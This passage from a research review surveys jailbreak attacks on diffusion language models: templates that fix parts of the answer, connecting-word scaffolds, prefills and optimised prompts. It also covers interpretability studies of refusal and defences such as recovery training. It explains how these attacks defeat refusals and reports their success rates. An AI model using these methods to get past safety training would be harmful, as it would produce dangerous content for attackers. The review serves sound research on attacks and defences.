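Xie and colleagues regard GCG as an upper limit on what an attacker can do to particular positions through the prompt, but it is not a limit on prompt attacks in general. Yamabe and Sakuma instead optimised a 20-token addition to the request to make a complete harmful answer more probable in the model's first prediction, when every position is still blank. On JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as judge, this succeeded 58.0% of the time on LLaDA and 49.5% on LLaDA-1.5. A version that estimated the answer's probability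 from random maskings succeeded only 20.0% of the time on LLaDA and took 4.3 hours per request instead of 0.2.

With the same requests, model and judge, fixing four tokens had succeeded 44.0% of the time and fixing eight had succeeded 68.7%, so the best optimised prompt was roughly as effective as a few scattered tokens. This is consistent with the 2% for the thirtieth token, because Yamabe and Sakuma's method did not have to put any particular phrase in the middle. An attacker who controls only the prompt can sometimes break the refusal as a whole but has little control over where compliant text appears.

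Both optimisation methods also use gradients, which normally require access to the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can fix tokens directly with far less effort.

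## Answers that are mostly fixed, with gaps for the model to fill

A template attack fixes text at many positions in a diffusion model's answer and leaves gaps for the model to fill. For a harmless question about a cat, a template could be "The cat sleeps on □ □ because □ □ □ and wakes up at □ □". An ordinary refusal would not fit into gaps this short, and it would make little sense next to the fixed words. The attacker does not change the request in the prompt.

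### DIJA and its re-runs

Wen and colleagues published the best-known template attack, DIJA, in July 2025. A left-to-right model, either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-4o, turned each harmful request into a template, and the diffusion model filled the template's gaps using its normal denoising loop. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o's templates. Qwen's templates were almost as successful. HarmBench's classifier judged the HarmBench outputs, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the JailbreakBench outputs.

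| Model | HarmBench, no attack | HarmBench, DIJA | JailbreakBench, no attack | JailbreakBench, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 17.7% | 60.0% | 0% | 81% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% | 58.8% | 1% | 82% |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.0% | 60.5% | 0% | 88% |
| MMaDA | 29.0% | 47.3% | 33% | 81% |

The change is largest for Dream. Every other attack that Wen and colleagues tried on HarmBench succeeded against it at most 7% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single compliant phrase late in the answer also had little effect on Dream. But when text was fixed throughout the answer, Dream was about as vulnerable as LLaDA.

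Several later studies used DIJA as a point of comparison. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MaskForge*, and Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, compared it with stronger attacks of their own, while Jeung and colleagues used it to test a defence. These are their rates for the undefended models:

| Study | LLaDA, HarmBench | LLaDA, JailbreakBench | Dream, HarmBench | Dream, JailbreakBench |
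|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeung and colleagues | 82.9% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | 75.8% | 70.0% | 74.6% | 79.0% |
| Gan and colleagues | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Gan and colleagues' HarmBench figures are identical to Wen and colleagues', so they are probably copied. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 85.5% for LLaDA, averaged over two judges.

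Some of the spread comes from differences in the requests. Jeung and colleagues used the first 160 HarmBench requests, and Ma and colleagues used a set of 200. The judges also differed, with Ma and colleagues using Qwen3-235B and Gan and colleagues using Llama Guard 4 for JailbreakBench. The exact success rate is therefore uncertain, but DIJA succeeded on well over half of the requests in every re-run.

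### Fixing only a few connecting words

Zhang, Xie and colleagues found in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) that much less fixed text can be enough. Their attack, PAD, fixes only a few harmless connecting words that put the parts of a text in order, and leaves the rest of the answer blank. On AdvBench requests, with a Gemini model as judge, PAD succeeded 86% of the time on LLaDA-Instruct, compared with 6% without an attack, and 97% of the time on MMaDA's instruction-tuned version, compared with 48%.

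The success rate depended heavily on the connecting words, ranging from 18% to 86% across the four sets that Zhang and colleagues tried on LLaDA-Instruct. When Ma and colleagues re-ran PAD on LLaDA, it succeeded 65% of the time on JailbreakBench and 53% on HarmBench.

PAD may do more than prevent refusals. Its connecting words may also give the model the outline of an answer to follow. LLaDA's base model has no refusal training, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to none of their plain requests and to 90% with PAD. Wang and colleagues had found that the same model gave harmful answers to 86% of requests without any fixed text, so the 0% probably depends on how Zhang and colleagues presented the requests.

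### One blank sentence

Jeung and colleagues tested an attack that supplies nearly the whole harmful answer and leaves one sentence blank for the model to fill. It succeeded more than 60% of the time against each of three versions of Dream that they had trained further with conventional methods, including one that had received extra training on refusals.

The blank in their printed example is much longer than the sentence the model wrote into it, so the model had room for a complete refusal but still supplied the missing step.

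### Adaptive search and the spread of the gaps

DIJA and PAD apply a small set of designs to every request. MaskForge instead searches for a structure that suits each request, using a model's ratings of earlier attempts as feedback, and keeps the structures that worked. On HarmBench, it succeeded 79.0% of the time on average across five diffusion models, compared with 64.8% for DIJA and 52.2% for PAD.

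Most of MaskForge's advantage over DIJA came from one newer model, LLaDA2.0-mini. On that model, DIJA succeeded 20.7% of the time, barely more than the 19.1% without any attack, while MaskForge succeeded 78.0% of the time. LLaDA2.0-mini therefore resists DIJA's templates but not templates in general. On MMaDA, DIJA did slightly better than MaskForge.

Ma and colleagues gave every attack the same number of queries per request, so extra attempts should not explain the difference. But the final judge and the model that guided the search are both Qwen3 models, so the search may have favoured outputs that Qwen3 judges tend to rate as harmful.

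Gan and colleagues studied where the fixed words should go. Their attack, RMT-Jailbreak, takes its fixed words from a harmful answer that another model wrote. On HarmBench, it succeeded 76.0% of the time against LLaDA and 76.5% against Dream. With 80% of the answer blank, spreading the fixed words evenly instead of leaving long unbroken gaps raised the success rate against LLaDA by 58 percentage points. The gain on JailbreakBench was 18 points.

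An attacker who uses this method already has a harmful answer, so they may gain little in practice. The result is more useful for understanding the diffusion model, which fills many small gaps much more harmfully than a few large ones.

Leaving more of the answer blank had opposite effects in the two studies. In Gan and colleagues' study, attack success on HarmBench fell from 97.8% with 30% of the answer blank to 85.5% with 90% blank. In Ma and colleagues' study, average attack success on JailbreakBench rose from 62.0% with 10% blank to 78.8% with 90% blank.

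The source of the fixed text probably explains this. Gan and colleagues took their fixed words from a harmful answer, so more of that answer was already there when they left fewer blanks. MaskForge is designed to leave the harmful content for the model to write, so fewer blanks gave the model less room to add any.

### Why templates work

Wen and colleagues give two reasons for DIJA's success. First, the model sees the text on both sides of a gap and tries to fit it. Second, the model fills several blanks in the same step, which is called parallel decoding, and they think this gives it less opportunity to notice and reject harmful text while writing. DIJA may also succeed because the template leaves no place for a refusal.

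Parallel decoding is the least convincing of these explanations. Jeung and colleagues ran DIJA with five decoding orders, including strictly left to right and right to left. Its success rate stayed between 77% and 88% on all three models they tested. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a particular order, but these results don't rule out parallel decoding, since a model can follow a fixed order and still fill several blanks per step.

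Bach and colleagues used their comparison of refusal and compliance words to measure the model's tendency to refuse before it had filled any blanks. They calculated how often a harmful request scored higher for refusal than a harmless one, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 86% to 90% for plain harmful requests but only 15% to 23% for those with DIJA templates, which means that a harmful request with a template usually scored lower for refusal than a harmless one. Parallel decoding cannot have caused this change, because decoding had not yet begun.

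Parallel decoding is also a less convincing explanation for why these attacks work, because left-to-right models write one token at a time and still often continue a harmful prefill. Wen and colleagues mention rejection sampling, in which software discards unwanted continuations, as an advantage of left-to-right models. But rejection sampling is added to ordinary generation, and software can also inspect a diffusion model's text between steps.

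The model's use of context on both sides of a gap is clearly part of the explanation, because otherwise the text after the gap could not affect what the model writes there. This also fits the results for decoding order, since a diffusion model that fills its blanks from left to right still has all the later fixed text as input.

Spreading out the fixed words puts more context next to each blank, as Gan and colleagues emphasise, but it also leaves gaps too short for a refusal. Their comparison changes both at once, which makes the effects of context and gap length harder to separate.

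Other results show that these attacks can work even when the model has room to refuse. PAD leaves long gaps, and the one-sentence test left space for a refusal. When Wen and colleagues varied the length of DIJA's gaps, the attack was weaker with about 10 blanks per gap than with somewhat more, and it often weakened again at about 50. If lack of room were the main cause, the shortest gaps should have worked best, although very short gaps also limit how much harmful detail the model can add.

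A better explanation is that the fixed text makes a refusal improbable even where there is room for one. Even harmless words can do this if an attacker fixes them in several places, because weak evidence of compliance adds up. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and each fixed fragment is only three times as likely in a compliant answer as in a refusal. If the fragments are independent within each kind of answer, n of them multiply the odds of compliance by 3ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of compliance rises to 16% after two fragments, 83% after five and 99.9% after ten. Fragments of a real answer are not independent, so the effect would usually be smaller.

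Researchers could separate the effect of the fixed words from the effect of limited space by keeping the words the same, varying only the length of the gaps, and checking whether the model refuses when it has more space. They could also hide the text after each gap until the model has filled it.

### Whose words the judge is rating

When the attacker supplies much of the answer, a judge may rate the attacker's words instead of the model's. Keyword rules are especially unreliable here. In Wen and colleagues' HarmBench test with Qwen's templates, 96.3% of attacks on LLaDA were successful according to the keyword rule, compared with 55.5% according to HarmBench's classifier.

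Better judges do not necessarily solve the problem. JailbreakBench's instructions for its judge, reproduced in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025), require harmful content with specific details, so an opening that merely agrees to help does not count. But the instructions treat the response as a single text and do not mark which parts the attacker wrote.

The studies limit the problem in different ways:

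- PAD fixes only harmless connecting words, so nearly all the harmful content must come from the model. This makes it the clearest evidence that a template can draw out harmful text.
- Wen and colleagues describe DIJA's fixed text as short, harmless fragments of at most ten words. Jeung and colleagues and Bach and colleagues, however, describe the fixed text in DIJA as harmful.
- MaskForge's fallback method blanks out the harmful passages of a draft before the diffusion model sees it. Ma and colleagues also score how harmful each output is from 1 to 5, which helps to identify answers that comply without giving useful detail.
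- Gan and colleagues have another model blank out any harmful words that remain visible. The other fixed words still come from a harmful answer and may reveal much of its content.
- In Jeung and colleagues' one-sentence test, nearly all the harmful text comes from the attacker, so the success rate depends heavily on whether the judge rates the whole answer or only the new sentence.

DIJA succeeded only 1.3% of the time on a version of LLaDA that Jeung and colleagues had trained to put end-of-answer markers in such gaps. This suggests that the fixed text alone is not enough for a harmful rating, since DIJA should otherwise have succeeded often on this version too. This evidence is weaker if the software cuts an answer at its first end marker, because the judge would then not see the fixed text after it.

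A direct measure of the model's contribution would need a control for each template. Researchers could fill the same gaps with neutral words and give both versions to the same judge:

model's contribution = share rated harmful with the model's words − share rated harmful with neutral words

If the judge rated 80% of the completed templates harmful with the model's words and 30% with neutral words in the gaps, the model's contribution would be 50 percentage points. The judge should also see which words the model wrote and rate whether they add harmful information that wasn't in the template. That would require checking facts, since a fluent sentence in a gap can be wrong. Nonsense should also be counted separately. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* reports a rate of broken outputs, such as empty or repetitive ones.

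### Resistance to attacks written for left-to-right models

Templates succeed on models that resist many older attacks. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the diffusion models LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream with attacks that change only the prompt in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*. PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on LLaDA 18% of the time on JailbreakBench, compared with 15% for the plain requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches for attack strategies automatically, succeeded 12% of the time. On HarmBench, these attacks succeeded less often on the diffusion models than on GPT-4o.

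He and colleagues suggest that denoising gradually moves an answer towards safety. At step t, they sampled completed answers from the model and measured D_t, the share without a safety-related phrase. Under the GCG prompt attack, D_t fell as denoising went on. They then assumed that each step multiplies it by at most some factor α below 1. Over 32 steps with α at 0.95, an initial value of 0.8 would fall to at most

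0.8 · 0.95³² ≈ 0.15

The formula follows from the assumption, which the measurements support only for some attacks. D_t is also a crude measure, since early samples may contain few recognisable refusals simply because the model has not yet formed proper sentences. Later steps can correct only the predictions that LLaDA has not yet committed.

The attacks may also be poorly suited to diffusion models, as Zhang and colleagues argue. GCG succeeded on LLaDA-1.5 only 16% of the time in He and colleagues' test. Yamabe and Sakuma's prompt optimisation, which was designed for diffusion models, reached 49.5% on the same model and benchmark. A low success rate for an attack designed for another kind of model is weak evidence that a diffusion model is safe.

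Reported resistance also varies greatly between studies. On HarmBench with LLaDA, PAIR had a success rate of 33% in He and colleagues' tests and 77.5% in Jeung and colleagues' tests. Answer length may explain part of this difference, since He and colleagues allowed 128 tokens and Jeung and colleagues allowed 512. With the same model and benchmark, AutoDAN, an earlier prompt search, had a success rate of 11.5% in Gan and colleagues' tests and 71.5% in Ma and colleagues' tests. Some of the high rates include weak answers. In Ma and colleagues' JailbreakBench test, PAIR succeeded on LLaDA 67% of the time, but the average harm score was only 1.31 out of 5.

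He and colleagues also got around the resistance without fixing any part of the answer, by placing the harmful request inside a harmless-looking completion task in the prompt. On JailbreakBench, this succeeded 86% of the time on LLaDA and 87% on LLaDA-1.5, slightly more than DIJA in Wen and colleagues' tests. On Dream it succeeded only 33% of the time, far below DIJA's 90% with Qwen's templates. The completion task was evidently enough for the LLaDA models, but fixing text in the answer made a large difference on Dream.

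Attacks through the prompt matter more for commercial models, because their users often cannot place blanks in an answer. Ma and colleagues note that Inception Labs already offers structured output, in which a diffusion model fills typed fields in parallel. However, they tested only open models, and a model could still refuse in a free-text field.

He and colleagues tried their prompt attack on Gemini Diffusion, Google's experimental diffusion model. It had no public API, so they entered ten JailbreakBench requests by hand, and five led to unsafe output. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. They fixed none of the answer's tokens, so the test does not show how the model would respond to a template.

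## Whether the model still recognises the harm

When an attacker makes a model comply by fixing parts of its answer, the fixed text may have hidden the harm, so that the model processes the request much like a harmless one. Or the model may still represent the request as harmful internally, but that representation no longer leads to a refusal. In that case, a developer can try to restore the link between the two, or build a monitor that detects the representation.

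Researchers cannot tell from the model's answers whether it still recognises the harm, so they examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Here, "recognises" means only that the activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests.

### Harm signals before and during the prefill

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. If h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, the probe computes

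harm score = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is close to 1 for harmful requests from AdvBench and close to 0 for ordinary instructions.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short prefill of agreement cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The requests that the model then complied with had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless ones. Across four small models from three families, the average score for requests they complied with was between 0.91 and 0.98.

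Part of this result is guaranteed in a left-to-right model. Later tokens cannot affect the activations at earlier ones, so the activations at the end of the prompt are identical with and without a prefill. However, the harm scores were high for the requests on which the attack succeeded, so a failure to recognise the harm does not explain the compliance. Kwon also tried a weaker prefill, after which the model refused 41 of 70 requests. In a random pair of a request the model refused and one it complied with, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The strength of the harm signal therefore seems to matter when the prefill is weak.

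In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) followed the signals through the prefill itself, where activations can change. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in the middle of the network affect the words the model is likely to produce, to track one group of words about refusing and another about harm. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal stayed above that level and remained detectable as the model wrote its answer. This is presumably why Any-Depth Alignment, a defence that repeats the markers opening the assistant's turn, can still prompt a refusal partway through an answer.

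Attacks that rewrite the prompt can hide the harm more thoroughly. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and refusal signals along two separate directions, each calculated as the difference between two averages of the model's activations. At the end of the prompt, an attack that gives the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal, and an attack that disguises the request as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its answer, the harm signal returned strongly under the persona attack and PAIR, but only weakly under the code attack.

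Chua and colleagues did not test prefills. They found their harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the topic of the text already written.

### Bringing the refusal back

Kwon next tested whether the missing refusal could be restored from inside the model. For 260 training requests, he averaged the activations at one middle layer over the first few generated tokens, once while the model refused normally and once while it complied after a prefill. The difference is a vector that points from complying to refusing:

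d = average while refusing − average while complying

Kwon then added d to the activations while the model answered 100 other harmful requests with the prefill in place. Refusals rose from about 0% to 74%. A random vector of the same size restored no refusals. On Phi-3-mini, the same procedure restored refusals in 69% of cases, and a random vector did so in 2%.

When Kwon added d to answers to harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. This result matters because d comes partly from a model in the middle of writing an apology, so it might have pushed any answer towards apologetic words. Whether adding d leads to a refusal therefore depends heavily on the request, which is good evidence that the model still recognises harm after the prefill and that this recognition can still affect the answer.

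The position control tests where in the answer a push has to come. In this control, Kwon used the direction associated with harm instead of d and kept the strength at each token the same unless stated otherwise.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals restored |
|---|---|
| First token of the answer only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |

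The "first half" is much shorter than half of a normal answer, because the whole stretch consisted of the prefill and 18 generated tokens. It ended about seven tokens after the prefill. The prefill tokens were essential to the effect, since Kwon restored at most 3% of refusals when adding the harm direction only to generated tokens. The vector d worked even when added only to generated tokens, so the harm direction is evidently only part of what distinguishes a refusing model from a complying one.

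### What changes to activations can prove

If adding a set of activations brings back a refusal, those activations are enough to cause one under the tested conditions. This does not show that the attack worked by removing them, or that the model normally refuses because of them.

The same limit applies to causal tracing, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from harmful prompts into matching harmless ones, using 40 pairs. Activations from the tokens just after the harmful word caused refusals most often, and those from the end of the prompt did so less often. Hu and colleagues built a monitor based on this finding. The experiment shows where a refusal can start, but other parts of the prompt may contribute too.

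Disabling part of a model tests whether a behaviour depends on that part, but the model may be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways. Kwon disabled every attention head (a part of the network that brings in information from other tokens) in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and the model still refused every time. When he disabled all of them at once, refusals disappeared, but only because the model produced gibberish. Neither result identifies a part of the network that controls refusal.

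Another difficulty is that almost any disturbance can stop a model from continuing in the direction set by a prefill. In one test, Kwon replaced the activations at the start of the answer with the average from harmful prompts, and refusals returned in 100% of cases. The average from harmless prompts also restored refusals in 100% of cases, so the effect did not depend on whether the prompts were harmful.

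Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in one of four models. Their defence pushes activations back towards refusal during the answer, and as a control they pushed in random directions instead. These are the attack success rates on StrongREJECT with a short prefill:

| Model | No intervention | Random directions | Refusal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
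| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 45.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 34.5% | 3.8% |

On Gemma, random pushes worked almost as well as pushes along the refusal directions, so this result is no evidence that those directions have a special meaning. The attack success rate also falls when the pushes make a model write nonsense, so researchers need to check that the model actually refused.

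One random vector is not enough as a control either. Kwon compared the harm direction with 24 random vectors, which restored 14% of refusals on average but ranged from 0% to 60% individually.

### Why a prefill is so hard to leave

A prefill might work by switching off a safety mechanism, or just because language models continue the text they are given. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill. Refusals on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

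A safety mechanism that recovers once the prefill stops suppressing it could explain this result alone. Kwon therefore repeated the test on the base model, which has no refusal training. Blocking attention to the prefill still cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B base model, blocking cut harmful content from 68% to 30%, while the control left it at 66%.

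The prefill therefore works mostly because models tend to continue the text they are given. Refusal training affects what happens when a model stops following the prefill, since the chat model often refuses at that point and the base model hasn't been trained to. This fits the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues measured.

Blocking attention restored only a minority of refusals, so the prefill must also act in other ways. One is its effect on the first generated token, which this test could not change. The return of refusals did not clearly replicate in the 7B chat model. Kwon's detailed experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

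### Refusal words that a diffusion model never commits

In a diffusion model, text fixed in the answer can change how the network processes the request, because activations depend on the text on both sides. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found usable information about refusal even at tokens that come before the user's instruction, which would be impossible in a left-to-right model. Kwon's guarantee that the activations at the end of the prompt stay the same therefore does not hold for diffusion models. To get the same protection, a monitor would have to process the prompt separately, without the partly filled answer.

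Fixed text may thus make these models less able to recognise the harm. This would fit Bach and colleagues' finding that DIJA templates lowered LLaDA's tendency to refuse before it had filled any blanks.

The nearest counterpart to Kwon's study comes from *Beyond Token Positions*, in which Wang and colleagues measured how refusal words come and go during denoising. They first compared each chat model with its base version and listed the tokens that became more probable early in answers to harmful requests. They then removed tokens that were also common in answers to harmless programming tasks. Over the first 16 positions of each answer, they measured three things:

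- A refusal signal is present if a listed token is the model's top prediction for one of these positions, even if the model never commits it.
- Commitment means that the model actually fills a position with a listed token.
- Persistence is the longest unbroken run of denoising steps, before a position is filled, in which the listed tokens' combined probability stays above a threshold. For LLaDA the threshold is 0.00589, set so that only 5% of the measurements on harmless prompts exceed it.

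Suppose the combined probability at one position over five steps is 0.002, 0.010, 0.030, 0.008 and 0.004. The three middle values are above LLaDA's threshold, so the persistence is three steps.

| Model and type of answer | Signal present | Refusal token committed | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
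| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Wang and colleagues conclude that unsafe answers usually contain some evidence of refusal, which fades before the model commits to it. The high commitment rate in safe answers is unsurprising, because nearly all of LLaDA's safe answers open with a stock refusal. The 98% for unsafe answers is more interesting, but it probably overstates how close the model came to refusing. A listed word counts as a signal if it is the top prediction at any of 16 positions, and LLaDA's list includes ordinary words such as "but", "information" and "provide", which could easily appear in a compliant answer. The same measurement on harmless requests would show how often the signal appears by chance.

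The persistence figures are stronger evidence, since the signal lasted about three times as long in LLaDA's safe answers as in its unsafe ones. But the threshold is below 1%, so a signal can count as persistent and still be far weaker than the competing words. These measurements also come from ordinary decoding, and the pattern may differ when an attacker has fixed a phrase in the answer.

### Safety mechanisms inherited from left-to-right models

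Some diffusion models start from the weights of a left-to-right model, as Dream did from Qwen2.5. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) found that such models keep the internal safety mechanism of the model they came from. Retraining a network to fill in blanks therefore does not erase what it learned about harmful requests.

That protection may not extend to partly filled answers, since Dream was about as vulnerable to DIJA's templates as LLaDA. A left-to-right model writes its answer in order, so a mechanism that developed in one didn't have to handle text fixed further along. Dream's developers also instruction-tuned the model after converting it, so it may have inherited a way of detecting harmful text more than a habit of refusing. It may also have inherited any weakness in the original mechanism.

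*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that a single direction was enough to control refusal in diffusion models but had no effect on a left-to-right model. This is weak evidence against inheritance, because separately trained networks can represent the same thing in different directions. A fair test would compare a diffusion model with the left-to-right model it came from.

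### Whether models disown forced answers

A simpler test of whether a model recognises what happened is to ask it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced the openings of ten open-weight models' answers to 1,085 harmful requests, then asked each model whether its answer was intended or accidental. Where the forced opening had changed whether a model refused, the model answered that it had intended the response 25.3% of the time on average.

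A low rate is not necessarily a sign of recognition, since a model might disown everything it is asked about. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured how often models claimed answers they had written without a prefill, and took the difference:

recognition gap = share of natural answers claimed − share of forced answers claimed

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 percentage points, and still claimed 12.7% of its forced answers. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

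The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer, the three larger Qwen3 models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. Their earlier disavowals therefore do not show that they could tell who had written the text.

The models may instead have been reacting to the answer's harmful content. Llama models most often explained that the answer broke their policies, while Gemma models most often said that their safety protocols had failed. When the forced text was harmless, the gap almost disappeared for the Qwen models but remained for Gemma. The follow-up question also lets the model write the opening of a new turn, where refusal training has its strongest effect.

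To test whether the recognition gap is linked to refusal, Nguyen and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing from six models' weights. The gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six. Removing random directions also closed part of the gap in four of the models, and in Qwen3-14B it worked about as well as removing the refusal direction. The difference was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap was 2.4 points after removing the refusal direction and 17.6 after removing random ones. Self-report thus seems to depend partly on refusal, though the strength of the evidence varies by model.

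In *Prefill Awareness*, Wang and colleagues tested harmless preferences and found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of inserted texts that opposed its usual choice, depending on where they inserted the text. The model never mistook its own text for inserted text. But identifying an inserted text was only loosely related to abandoning that text's position, and one occurred without the other in 32% to 40% of trials.

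Training models to report forced answers can make the attack more effective. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to say that their natural answers were their own and that forced ones were not, and the recognition gap widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. But prefill attacks then succeeded more often on most of the models, with the largest increase, 28.6 percentage points, on Gemma-3-27B. The researchers suggest this happens because a model uses the same weights to answer the follow-up question and to continue the prefill, so training on one task can change how it does the other.

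## Making left-to-right models refuse after a bad opening

Ordinary refusal training includes few or no answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The most direct remedy is to write such answers and train on them. Other methods make the model reassess its answer partway through or record a decision before it replies.

### Recovery examples

In 2024 Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Training minimised the average of

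0.2 · [−log π(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + 0.8 · [−log π(y′ | x′)]

In the second term, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's answer. This term discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. The harmful tokens are only context, so this training does not teach the model to write them. In a typical example, the harmful text breaks off mid-sentence and a refusal follows.

Qi and colleagues then fixed the opening tokens of harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests and measured how often the attack succeeded:

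| Harmful tokens fixed | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Usefulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

All of these prefills were shorter than the 100-token maximum in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer ones in *Any-Depth Alignment*, using text from harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They counted a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. Recovery training partly carried over to these longer prefills. With 500 tokens fixed, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused at most 1.3%.

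The protection also weakened quickly. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the refusal rate with 100 fixed tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained Llama-2 lost less safety than the original model under harmless fine-tuning, so durability may depend on the model or on the test. Harmful fine-tuning still made their model unsafe.

The effect of recovery training on wrongful refusals is less clear. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, Zhang and colleagues list 14.0% for the original Gemma model and 12.8% for the recovery-trained one. They describe their figures for recovery training as increases over the original, which would put the recovery-trained model's rate near 27%, but they do not state that rate.

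### A chance to refuse at every token

Each recovery example teaches only one switch from harmful text to a refusal. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, added a second term that teaches the switch at every position. If s is a single refusal word, their loss for a harmful request is

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) − Σ log P(s | x, h₁, …, h_{t−1}), summed over every position t in h

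A 200-token harmful answer contributes one switch through the first term and 200 through the second. Yuan and colleagues trained base models on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions. They tested the two terms separately on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 against two attacks. The completion attack removes the chat markers so the model continues the request as plain text, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task.

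| Training | Completion attack | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Harmful openings only | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| Refusal word at every position only | 5.0% | 28.0% |
| Both | 4.0% | 21.5% |

The refusal word at every position accounts for most of the improvement. Its benefit goes beyond contrasting safe answers with harmful ones, since DPO on the same answers did not help against CodeAttack.

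However, neither attack is a prefill. The closest test used a fixed opening that began as a refusal and then turned towards compliance. The model stayed safe on every request, so it could still refuse after the fixed opening had already used a refusal word. But the test used only one opening, which did not contain a long stretch of harmful text.

General helpfulness barely changed, but wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest questions to the training data, wrongful refusals on the remaining questions fell to 18.0%, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The added and test questions both came from XSTest, so wrongful refusals might fall less on other harmless requests.

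### Reinserting the start of the assistant's turn

Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses the assistant header, the short run of markers that chat software places between the user's message and the answer. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse directly after these markers. In the simpler version, the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and adds the header again at the end of a temporary copy of the conversation. The model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software shows it and stops the answer. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the model continues its original answer.

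The other version applies a probe, like the one Kwon used to compute harm scores, to the activations at the reinserted header instead of generating a continuation. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, reading the activations every 25 tokens. On validation data it was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, and it did better than probes on the last generated token.

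They also examined how the activations changed with answer length. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped right after the prompt. As the answer grew, they became easier to separate at the reinserted header but harder to separate at the last generated token. A likely reason is that the purpose of a disguised request becomes clear only in the answer. This would also explain why Kwon, whose requests were openly harmful, could detect harm at the end of the prompt. The trend is based on two-dimensional projections, which can exaggerate how well groups separate, and the 99.5% figure combines different answer lengths.

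The defences performed very differently on Gemma-2-9B with 500 harmful tokens fixed. These are refusal rates, so higher is better:

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
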